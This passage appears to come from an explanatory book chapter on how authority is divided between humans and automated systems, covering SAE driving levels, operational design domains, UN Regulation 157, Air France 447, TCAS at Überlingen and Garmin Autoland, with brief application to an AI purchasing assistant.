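Much of the industry calls the more capable of these features "Level 2+", and sometimes "L2++". J3016 rules out fractional or qualified levels because they blur who does what. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021) reports that Liza Dixon, a human-machine interaction researcher, cited this rule when she called such labels meaningless. That is too harsh, because the labels can help a buyer who wants to know whether a car can turn left at a junction. But the plus sign suggests that the driver has a little less to do than at Level 2, although she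 has the same duty to watch the road.

A more serious worry is that a company could build a feature that handles everything in its domain and call it Level 2 just by telling the driver to watch. The label would be wrong, because SAE defines a Level 2 feature as having only a limited ability to detect and respond to events. But this would be hard to prove, since even many uneventful road tests can't show that the feature handles every event. If liability begins at Level 3, the company also has a financial reason to leave the question unresolved.

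### The ladder that SAE disowns

SAE states that its levels, numbered 0 to 5, are nominal, meaning that the numbers are only names, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. People still tend to read the numbers as stages of progress. A higher level is not necessarily harder to build. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

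Carmakers have not moved steadily up the levels. According to S&P Global, BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series facelift in 2026, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its system from the S-Class and EQS, because the systems are expensive, work in few conditions and attract few buyers. Both companies are also launching more advanced Level 2 systems, which can assist on far more of a typical journey despite their lower level.

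SAE's disclaimer is only partly convincing, though. From Level 1 to Level 4, each step keeps the system's existing tasks and adds another, so the levels rank the machine's role but not its scope. SAE acknowledges that role and operating conditions are independent, and that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity.

Stayton and Stilgoe think that this simplification has misdirected public debate. They point out that Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the low-speed pods on dedicated tracks at Heathrow Airport are both Level 4, although they have little in common. They also regard Level 5 as utopian, because every real system depends on constraints. They want to replace the numbered levels with descriptions of where a system works and what it needs from roads, infrastructure and other road users.

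SAE can fairly reply that its usage specification would distinguish the minivans from the pods. However, J3016 covers how to describe an operating domain in much less detail than who performs which driving tasks, and companies can advertise a level without its domain. Stayton and Stilgoe's complaint therefore applies more strongly to how people use the levels than to a complete SAE description.

Auto Innovators (2022), the US car industry's trade association, complained to SAE that consumers and policymakers persistently confuse Level 2 with Levels 3 to 5, especially over what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. Researchers also get the terms wrong. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticises a survey that asked people to define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked their answers against "the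 SAE definition of self-driving". SAE has no such definition, and J3016 advises against using the term.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, has proposed describing consumer vehicles by what the driver does: eyes-on and hands-on, eyes-on and hands-off, eyes-off, or no driver. The cross-town feature would be eyes-on and hands-off. That label is a clearer instruction to the driver than "Level 2" and distinguishes the feature from those that require a hand on the wheel. "Eyes-off" is less clear because it could describe either a Level 3 or a Level 4 feature, and the driver can sleep only with Level 4.

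## Operating domains: limits on where and when a system may act

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, which can include road types, a top speed, the weather, the light, the time of day and an area on a map. A domain covers only the conditions for acting, while the purchasing assistant's scope also covered the kinds of action it could take.

SAE International's usage specifications pair a level with a domain, such as Level 3 in heavy traffic on designated motorways, or Level 4 at low speed in designated city centres. The level and the domain vary independently. For example, adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether a carmaker designs it for high speeds, low speeds or all speeds.

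A high level is easier to reach in a small domain. Airport shuttles operate at Level 4 on a fixed course that is protected from the weather and separated from other traffic by barriers. An engineer can therefore reach Level 4 either by improving the system or by restricting the domain to conditions the existing system can handle.

Shrinking a feature's domain by adding conditions reduces the time the feature is available, because it works as designed only when every condition holds. If five conditions each hold for 80% of a driver's time on the road, independently of one another, all five hold at once for only 0.8⁵ of that time, or about 33%.

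### How a maker writes a domain

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published a method for describing the operating domain of a fleet of Level 4 vehicles (AVSC, 2020). The developer identifies the roads, describes their fixed features, lists the constraints on using them, and turns the result into a narrative for regulators and the public. For an imaginary hospital shuttle, the route might be a two-mile loop with four sets of traffic lights and a 30 mph limit. The constraints might include avoiding a school zone at certain hours. In the narrative, the developer might tell residents that the shuttle runs on the loop from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., except in snow.

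Engineers need measurable limits for conditions such as snow. In a draft for automated urban shuttles, the European Commission (2021) asked for the minimum visibility in fog, the heaviest rain and snowfall, the deepest standing water, the strongest wind, and the range of light and temperature in which the vehicle can operate.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which went on sale in Germany in 2024, had a typical operating domain for a consumer car. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). It did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. It did work in the dark, which BMW Group (2023) highlighted at the launch.

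The maker sets most of these boundaries, and SAE notes that expected revenue and risk management can shape them as well as technical limits. According to AVSC, an outside tester cannot discover the whole domain by driving the car, because the domain is part of the product's design. A city can ban driverless cars from certain streets at certain hours, but it depends on the maker to disclose the other limits.

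### Who keeps the car inside its domain

A Level 3 or Level 4 feature must not engage outside its domain, and must monitor the domain's limits while it is driving. Level 1 and Level 2 features don't have to do either. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road anyway, so SAE leaves her to decide whether the feature suits the conditions. The person in a Level 3 car may be reading, and might not notice thickening fog if the system fails to detect it.

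The exemption for Level 2 makes sense only if drivers know the domain and keep to it. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had intended Autopilot for roads without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board then recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. SAE's definitions allow this restriction at Level 2 but don't require it.

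Enforcing a domain also takes judgement about brief lapses. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It can continue for a while using its map and the car in front, and it prompts the human to take over if the lines stay faded for longer. Treating every gap in the paint as the end of its domain would interrupt the user constantly, but if it waited too long, it might drift out of its lane.

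### UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157 sets a legal operating domain for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without input from the driver. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

UN Regulation No. 157 originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*), and an early UN text covered only passenger cars. In June 2022, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted an amendment that raised the maximum to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The amended rules took effect in January 2023 and also cover buses and lorries (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

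The drafters presented 60 km/h as a first step for a new kind of system whose safety was complicated to evaluate. Their other limits address particular hazards more directly. Pedestrians and cyclists must be banned from the road, and a physical barrier must separate the two directions of traffic, so that nothing should cut across the car's path. To go faster than 60 km/h, a system must also be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. This is probably because a car stopped in the middle lane of a fast motorway is in much more danger than one stopped in a traffic jam.

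The top speed also depends on the sensors, because the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed the system uses. Let d be the distance at which the sensors reliably recognise an obstacle and a the car's braking deceleration. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed from which the car can stop within d is

v = √(2ad)

If fog halves d, v falls by a factor of √2, so a system that could drive at 130 km/h in clear air should go no faster than about 92 km/h. The regulation allows for this by separating the top speed the manufacturer declares for ideal conditions from a lower one the system sets as conditions worsen.

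The driver can switch the system on only if she is in her seat, belted and available to take over. The system checks her availability through signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and needs at least two of them within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and if she does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to intervene. A driver who dozes off therefore takes the car outside its permitted conditions, even on a clear, dry motorway.

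After a transition demand, events follow a fixed order:

| Time since the demand | What happens if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Any film or game on the car's screens stops, and the car keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning escalates and includes a vibration or similar signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, with its hazard lights on |
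| End of the manoeuvre | The car is stationary, and the system stays off until someone restarts the engine |

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence. If the car or the system has a severe fault, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

When the system knows in advance that its domain will end, for instance at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to complete the manoeuvre before then. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed v for the ten seconds before that, the warning distance D, in metres, must satisfy

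D ≥ 10v + v²/8

with v in metres per second. At 60 km/h this comes to about 200 metres, and at 130 km/h to about 520 metres. A map can give that much warning of an exit, but not of a load falling from a lorry. In that case, the system issues the demand as soon as it detects the load, and may have to brake or swerve long before the driver is ready. The domain therefore has to include some situations in which the system will go on to ask for help.

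These rules also meet Inagaki and Sheridan's objection to SAE's Level 3, because a car under Regulation 157 may not give up control and leave nobody driving. Researchers have separately tested, in experiments on takeover times, whether ten seconds is enough for someone who was absorbed in a film.

### The cars that went on sale

Honda was first to market in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in Japan. The Japanese government had approved the car the previous November, before the UN regulation took effect. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot and BMW with Personal Pilot L3. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February 2026 that these were the only two Level 3 options in Germany, with Drive Pilot working at up to 95 km/h and Personal Pilot L3 at up to 60 km/h. According to WardsAuto, the American version of Drive Pilot worked only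 in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph.

| Car | Where | Top speed with the system on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan | 50 km/h | Honda no longer makes the model |
| Mercedes S-Class and EQS | Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Paused |
| Mercedes S-Class and EQS | California and Nevada | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Paused |
| BMW 7 Series | Germany | 60 km/h | Dropped from the 2026 facelift |

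The Mercedes pause became public in January 2026, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), and BMW confirmed its own decision two months later. BMW had charged €5,110 for the option. Mercedes blamed the difficulty of state-by-state certification in the US and doubts about the system's value to customers. Its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, also thinks the company moved too early. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, but not before 2030, according to Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

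InsideEVs attributes Drive Pilot's limited abilities partly to regulation, an explanation that may be fair in the US but is less convincing in Germany. BMW launched a system there that worked only up to 60 km/h, about a year after the UN limit became 130 km/h. The extra technical demands above 60 km/h, or the cost of meeting them, probably mattered more than the legal maximum.

Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that the Level 2 system Mercedes is launching instead will let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph on some American highways. WNOZ's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* gives a limit of 130 km/h for the German version. The new system helps on most of the journey, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The old one let her read a book, but only in slow traffic, so neither system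 allows everything the other does.

Mercedes and BMW both concluded that their customers would rather have the larger domain. Their experience shows that a permission approved by the regulator can still be too narrow to be worth paying for. It provides little evidence about whether Level 3 is safe.

### A domain for a system that reads text

The purchasing assistant's surroundings consist mostly of emails, invoices and web pages. Ordinary software can check some conditions as easily as a car checks its speed, such as whether a supplier is on the approved list or an order falls within office hours. Other conditions depend on what the text means. A company might want the assistant to handle routine reorders and leave disputes to the buyer, but no simple measurement shows whether an email is part of a dispute. Unlike weather, text can also be written to deceive, as when a fraudster makes an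 email look like a routine reorder.

One solution is to simplify the assistant's surroundings, as airports did for their shuttles. Suppliers could fill in a form with a product code, a quantity and a price, and anything in free text would go to the buyer. The company could then enforce the domain strictly, but it would lose much of the benefit of having an assistant that can interpret free text.

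A domain can also be defined by topic. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source toolkit from Nvidia for doing this. The developer writes sample messages for each kind of request and specifies how the system should respond to it. The software finds the samples closest in meaning to a new message, and a language model uses them to classify it. This can stop a purchasing assistant from giving medical advice. It is less useful against an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and asks for payment to a new bank account, because the request is on topic but may still be fraudulent.

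A third approach is to look for inputs unlike those on which developers trained or tested the system. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried a simple version on classifiers of images, text and speech. A classifier gives each possible label k a probability p(k | x) for an input x. The test treats x as unfamiliar if the highest of these probabilities falls below a threshold t:

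maxₖ p(k | x) < t

The highest probability tended to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, so the test works better than chance, but it is not reliable enough to enforce a boundary by itself. When the researchers gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier still assigned a digit with 91% probability. The test is harder to apply to an agent that writes free text, because the agent has no short list of labels to compare.

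Even a good detector will produce many false alarms if few inputs are outside the domain. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages to the purchasing assistant are outside its domain, and a detector flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. The buyer receives 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 20 is real, and she may soon start dismissing them without reading them.

The driving approach transfers best to AI systems with measurable inputs. Shajari's trading agent, for example, could compare current price swings with those in the calm markets where it was evaluated. Europe's aviation regulator has similarly proposed that developers of machine-learning components for aircraft specify the permitted range of each input and monitor the inputs in operation.

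An AI agent also needs a safe way to stop when it leaves its domain. The purchasing assistant can stop more easily than a car at 130 km/h, because it can usually hold an order until the buyer returns. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable, so its designers would have to identify safe stopping points before it starts.

Nobody can yet reliably detect when a text-reading system has left its domain, so a company can probably protect itself better by limiting what the system can do, for example by giving the purchasing assistant a payment card with a $500 limit.

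## Operating modes in aircraft

An operating mode is a configuration of a system that determines what the system may do while the mode is engaged. A level describes a class of systems and a domain describes a set of conditions, while a mode describes how one machine is configured at a particular moment. An Airbus A330 stays in the same mode when its surroundings change from clear air to cloud. If ice in the cloud then blocks its speed sensors, its flight control computers change mode almost at once, and the same movement of the pilot's stick can have a different effect.

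Modes let designers give one machine a lot of authority in some situations and very little in others. For each mode, designers have to decide what triggers it and whether the crew can overrule the machine. The crew has to keep track of which mode the machine is in.

### Flight control laws on the A330

A pilot flies the A330 with a small stick beside the seat. The stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The rule that converts stick movements into surface movements is called a control law.

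Under normal law, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft past set limits on pitch, bank, speed, load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight) and angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators, a pilot under normal law cannot stall the A330 even by holding the stick fully back. If the engines lack the thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends without stalling.

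Certain failures make the computers revert to a law with fewer limits.

| Law | What the stick controls | Limits on the pilot | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor in pitch, rate of roll | All five | None: this is the usual law |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | Fewer, with no limit on angle of attack | A fault in the horizontal stabiliser or an elevator |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor in pitch, but the surfaces directly in roll | Fewer still, though the load factor limit remains | Airspeed readings that disagree |
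| Direct | The surfaces directly | None | Failure of all three inertial reference units, which sense the aircraft's motion |

The purchasing assistant's permissions had no single order, but these modes do, at least roughly. If R is the set of flight conditions a pilot can reach with the stick, then

R(normal) ⊆ R(alternate) ⊆ R(direct)

Each reversion transfers authority from the computers to the pilot, because the computers can't enforce limits reliably when their measurements are wrong. An A330 has three sources of airspeed, and its computers normally use the median. One bad reading then does no harm, since readings of 272, 271 and 97 knots give 271. But if two probes ice up and the readings are 272, 100 and 97, the computers use 100 even though 272 is correct.

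The computers therefore also reject a reading that strays too far from the other two, and they revert to alternate 2 law if the remaining two then disagree. They revert to it as well if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. The aircraft would have to decelerate at about 1.6 g to slow that quickly, so a blocked probe is much more likely.

If the computers kept their authority while using a false speed, they might counteract the pilot's inputs to prevent a danger that did not exist. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software counteracted pilots in this way when it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airbus's designers avoided that failure by having the computers give up authority when their data is unreliable. The drawback is that the pilots receive full control just after something has gone wrong, with less information than usual.

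On Boeing's 777, by contrast, the pilot can override the computers. Near a limit, the computers make the controls heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. The computers also drop these protections after certain failures.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, through a belt of storms near the equator. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

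| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The computers reverted to alternate law, and the copilot at the controls began pulling the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds, and mentioned alternate law |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the copilot flying applied full thrust but kept pulling back |
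| About 1 minute | The speed readings agreed again, and the aircraft neared its peak of about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The original fault was small. The engines and control surfaces worked throughout, and the speed display on each side was wrong for about a minute at most. Under alternate 2 law, the aircraft would have stayed almost level if no one had moved the stick forward or back. It needed corrections in roll, where the stick now moved the surfaces directly. The copilot overcorrected the roll and pulled back sharply at the same time. One of the BEA's hypotheses is that he struggled to combine the different kinds of handling in pitch and roll.

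Both copilots had some information about the mode. One read the change to alternate law aloud within seconds, but the display showed only that protections were lost, without specifying which. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The computers had detected that the speed sensors disagreed, but none of the display's messages identified this. The investigators think the copilot who was flying may not have understood what alternate law implied, and may have shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. If so, the stall warning made no sense to him. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast.

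The warning then misled the crew further. Below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning to avoid false alarms. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced the warning.

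The BEA's review of earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise suggests that the Air France 447 crew was not unusually poor. Almost every crew that heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, and crews tended not to apply the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. Those flights ended safely, however, so the reversion to alternate law did not usually lead to disaster. On Air France 447, a pilot also made a sharp nose-up input that nobody fully corrected.

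Although the angle-of-attack sensors were working, the computers could not reliably set the limit for stall protection. The angle at which the A330 approaches a stall falls as its Mach number (its speed relative to sound) rises, and the Mach number comes from the same probes that had iced up. In cruise, the gap between the normal angle and the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to losing roughly 40 knots, so a small error in the limit would have mattered.

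Giving the pilots authority was therefore defensible, but they should have been told the cause, since the computers had already detected that the speeds were inconsistent. The pilots were also unprepared, because neither copilot had practised manual flying at high altitude. The BEA recommended training exercises that cover all the reversion laws, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

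### Mode confusion

An operator can understand every mode of a machine and still act as if it were in a different one. In 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, flew into a mountain in France, killing 87 people. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the likely cause was that a pilot failed to change the autopilot's mode before entering a command. The crew probably wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, 3.3 degrees is only about 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft descended more than three times as fast as intended.

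Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that having many modes adds flexibility but also makes more work for the supervisor. The supervisor must know more about the system to choose a mode, and must also keep track of which mode is active and what the automation is doing. Designers who add modes without supporting this extra work create new opportunities for error.

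Keeping track of the mode is harder when the machine changes it by itself. An autopilot set to climb to 30,000 feet will switch to holding that altitude when it gets there, and some autopilots also change mode to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot who has touched nothing for a minute can therefore find the aircraft in a mode that nobody selected. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper that cites four airline accidents involving mode problems, attributes these problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what will happen next.

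In one experiment, 20 experienced pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with tasks that tested their understanding of the flight management system. They handled the standard tasks well, but had gaps in their knowledge that could matter in unusual situations when time was short. A pilot could fly normally for years without discovering such a gap.

Air France 447 also had a mode problem in its flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's control inputs. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings became unreliable, and they reappeared several times. By the second stall warning they were in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither copilot announced the change. The BEA thinks the copilot flying may have followed the bars, believing they would keep him at his cruising altitude. Guidance that disappears and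 comes back probably looks to a pilot under stress as if it has been checked.

### Collision avoidance: an alert, an instruction or a manoeuvre

Most airliners carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, known as TCAS, which warns of nearby aircraft without relying on ground controllers. It exchanges radio signals with other aircraft's transponders and estimates how soon they might collide. If r is the distance to the other aircraft and c the speed at which the gap is closing, the estimate is basically

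τ = r / c

Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second. At high altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart, and a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds, when they are just under 9 nautical miles apart.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the pilot does |
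|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory only | Shows the other aircraft and sounds an alert | Looks for it and prepares to act |
| Resolution advisory, flown by hand | Also gives a vertical instruction, such as to climb | Disconnects the autopilot and follows the instruction |
| Resolution advisory, flown by autopilot | Also sends the instruction to the autopilot | Watches, and can disconnect the autopilot |

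The traffic advisory is the weakest form of decision support. A resolution advisory resembles level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it recommends one action and leaves the pilot to carry it out. But the rules require pilots to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and the scale doesn't include this obligation because it covers only who acts.

Crews select the advisory-only mode when they might be unable to follow an instruction safely, such as after an engine failure, when the aircraft may not be able to climb as fast as a TCAS instruction requires. Some operators also use the mode near closely spaced parallel runways, where normal traffic would set off needless instructions. Below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground, the system automatically stops issuing resolution advisories, because a sudden manoeuvre there could be more dangerous than the traffic.

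Two aircraft using full TCAS coordinate by radio so that one climbs while the other descends. If one is in advisory-only mode, it doesn't coordinate, and the other has to do all the avoiding. A crew that forgets to switch back to full mode after leaving a busy airport therefore also reduces the protection of every aircraft it meets.

Airbus introduced the autopilot version on the A380 in 2009. Pilots who fly an advisory by hand sometimes react late, too gently or in the wrong direction, while an autopilot can start the right manoeuvre at once. The pilot can still take over, but the manoeuvre now goes ahead if the pilot does nothing, as an action does under the purchasing assistant's veto rule.

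### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working two positions alone, noticed the danger late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

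The 757's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending on the controller's instruction, and they continued when he repeated it. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS depends on the two aircraft moving apart vertically. If one climbs at 1,500 feet a minute while the other descends at the same rate, the gap between them grows by 50 feet every second, but if both descend at that rate, it stays the same. Either instruction to the Tupolev could have worked if everyone had acted on the same plan. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen, so he did not know that he was sending the Tupolev down while the 757 was also descending.

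German investigators criticised the controller's late action and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, but they also found that the international rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS had been in service for years without a sufficiently clear rule on whether pilots should follow it or the controller when the two conflicted. Aviation authorities then made explicit that a pilot must follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, and that a controller who learns of one must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Later TCAS software can also reverse an advisory when it detects that both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

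When a TCAS instruction conflicts with a controller's, pilots now follow TCAS, although controllers usually know far more about the surrounding traffic. This makes sense because TCAS coordinates both aircraft directly and updates its estimates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. A clear order of authority mattered more than perfect advice, because it can be more dangerous for two crews to follow different adequate plans than for both to follow the same mediocre one.

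### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. They can also become so disoriented or absorbed in a target that they don't notice the ground approaching. For these cases, the US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16s in 2014, and later to other fighters.

The computer continuously compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

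The designers' main difficulty was unwanted activation. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that grabbed the controls during a legitimate low pass would be dangerous, and pilots would soon switch it off. It therefore has to wait until after the moment when a competent pilot would have acted. For a jet diving at an angle γ and speed v, the height lost in a pull-up at n times gravity g is approximately

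h = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 210 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. It loses another 125 metres for each second the system waits before starting the pull-up, so the system can wait only briefly and needs an accurate terrain map.

In 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them might have recovered without help, and both organisations have reasons to count generously. But the case for the system is very strong when the pilot is unconscious, because nobody else on board can fly the jet.

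### Emergency landing without a pilot

Many light aircraft carry one pilot and passengers who can't fly. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, developed Emergency Autoland to land these aircraft if the pilot can't. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), the Piper M600 was the first aircraft approved for it, in 2020. The system selects an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

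FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice for other pilots, lists three ways to activate it:

- A pilot in distress or a passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If there is no response, it activates.
- A separate mode, which descends automatically when cabin pressure is low, finishes its descent. If the pilot does not then respond, Autoland activates.

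The system broadcasts a Mayday call, waits 25 seconds for controllers to clear the way and then turns towards its chosen airport. It has very broad authority for a system with such large gaps in its information. It avoids terrain and significant weather, but it doesn't avoid other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or check whether a runway is closed, so other traffic has to keep out of its way. A pilot can still cancel it and take back control.

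These gaps are acceptable only because Garmin's system is meant for a narrow emergency. Airliners' automatic landing systems, which are routinely used in very low visibility, need duplicated or triplicated equipment. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that meeting the airliner standard of no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours would have put Garmin's system out of reach of most small aircraft. Garmin argued for lower reliability because an aircraft that has lost its only pilot will probably crash anyway, and regulators generally agreed.

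Let q be the chance per flight hour that the pilot is incapacitated, and f the chance that Autoland fails once activated. Crashes caused by the two combined occur at a rate of qf per flight hour. With the made-up values q = 10⁻⁶ and f = 10⁻³, this is one crash per billion flight hours, even though Autoland fails once in every thousand uses. The calculation changes when the pilot is fit, because the alternative to Autoland is no longer a near-certain crash. If that pilot would fail to land safely only once in 10,000 attempts, using Autoland would make the landing ten times as risky.

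### The first real landing

According to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, manufacturers had fitted Autoland to more than 800 new aircraft by mid-2024, and nobody had yet used it for an incapacitated pilot. In the first reported real use, on 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing.

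Two pilots were flying without passengers when their aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and the automatic descent mode and Autoland engaged. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said that they chose to leave Autoland on because the situation was complex and they wanted to keep every available tool. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* notes that the aircraft was wrongly announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio while both pilots were conscious.

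The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use it too, and US rules let a captain deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires. It is harder to judge whether the crew was wise to use Autoland. A sudden loss of pressure can impair a pilot's judgement without the pilot noticing, so the crew may have been less likely than usual to land safely themselves. However, Autoland's safety case had assumed that nobody on board could fly the aircraft.

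That assumption had also shaped the controls. Garmin wanted to keep frightened passengers away from the autopilot's disconnect button, and gave less thought to what a working pilot would need. One of the King Air's pilots said on the radio that they could communicate only on the emergency frequency. The manual omits the fact that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. If a vehicle had rolled onto the runway, the crew would have had to realise that the system would not go around, then disconnect it and climb away by hand.

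Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer, because it removes the chance of errors between human and machine. The FAA's design standard gives similar advice about practised routines. The pilots on this flight brought back the chance of such errors by continuing to supervise a system that Garmin had built to work without them. In The Air Current's view, they would almost certainly have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly.

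Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA is investigating the event. The FAA could write a stricter rule against use by fit pilots, but a crew in trouble will probably still use whatever seems most likely to get them down. Pilots once criticised others for using the parachute that Cirrus fits to its light aircraft when they might have landed without it. Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and using it has become normal. If using Autoland becomes normal too, Garmin will need to give supervising pilots a usable radio and a clear list of what the system can't do, and regulators will need to reconsider a reliability standard they set for an aircraft with nobody able to fly it.

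## Supervision and handover at the middle levels

The King Air's pilots supervised a machine through one emergency landing. A Level 2 car asks its driver to supervise on every trip, sometimes for hours and usually without any training. In both cases the machine is supposed to do most of the work while a human covers for its failures. That arrangement rests on four premises:

1. The human will notice trouble.
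2. The human will have time to act.
3. The human will still have the skill to act well.
4. The machine will know when to ask for help.

At Level 2, the driver monitors the road, so safety depends mainly on her noticing trouble. The system does the monitoring at Level 3 and has to signal the driver to take over early enough. At both levels, the driver needs the time and skill to respond.

A better machine doesn't always make the combination safer. Let e be the rate of machine errors that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and m the share of those errors that the driver misses. Then

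crash rate = e × m

Suppose a crude system makes one error every 1,000 km that will cause a crash unless the driver catches it, and its wary driver misses one in 1,000. That gives one crash per million kilometres. An improved system makes such an error only every 10,000 km, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one in 50. The car now crashes once every 500,000 km, twice as often as before, although the system is ten times as reliable. These numbers are made up, and the actual effect depends on how much less attention drivers pay as the system improves.

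### Automation helps until it fails

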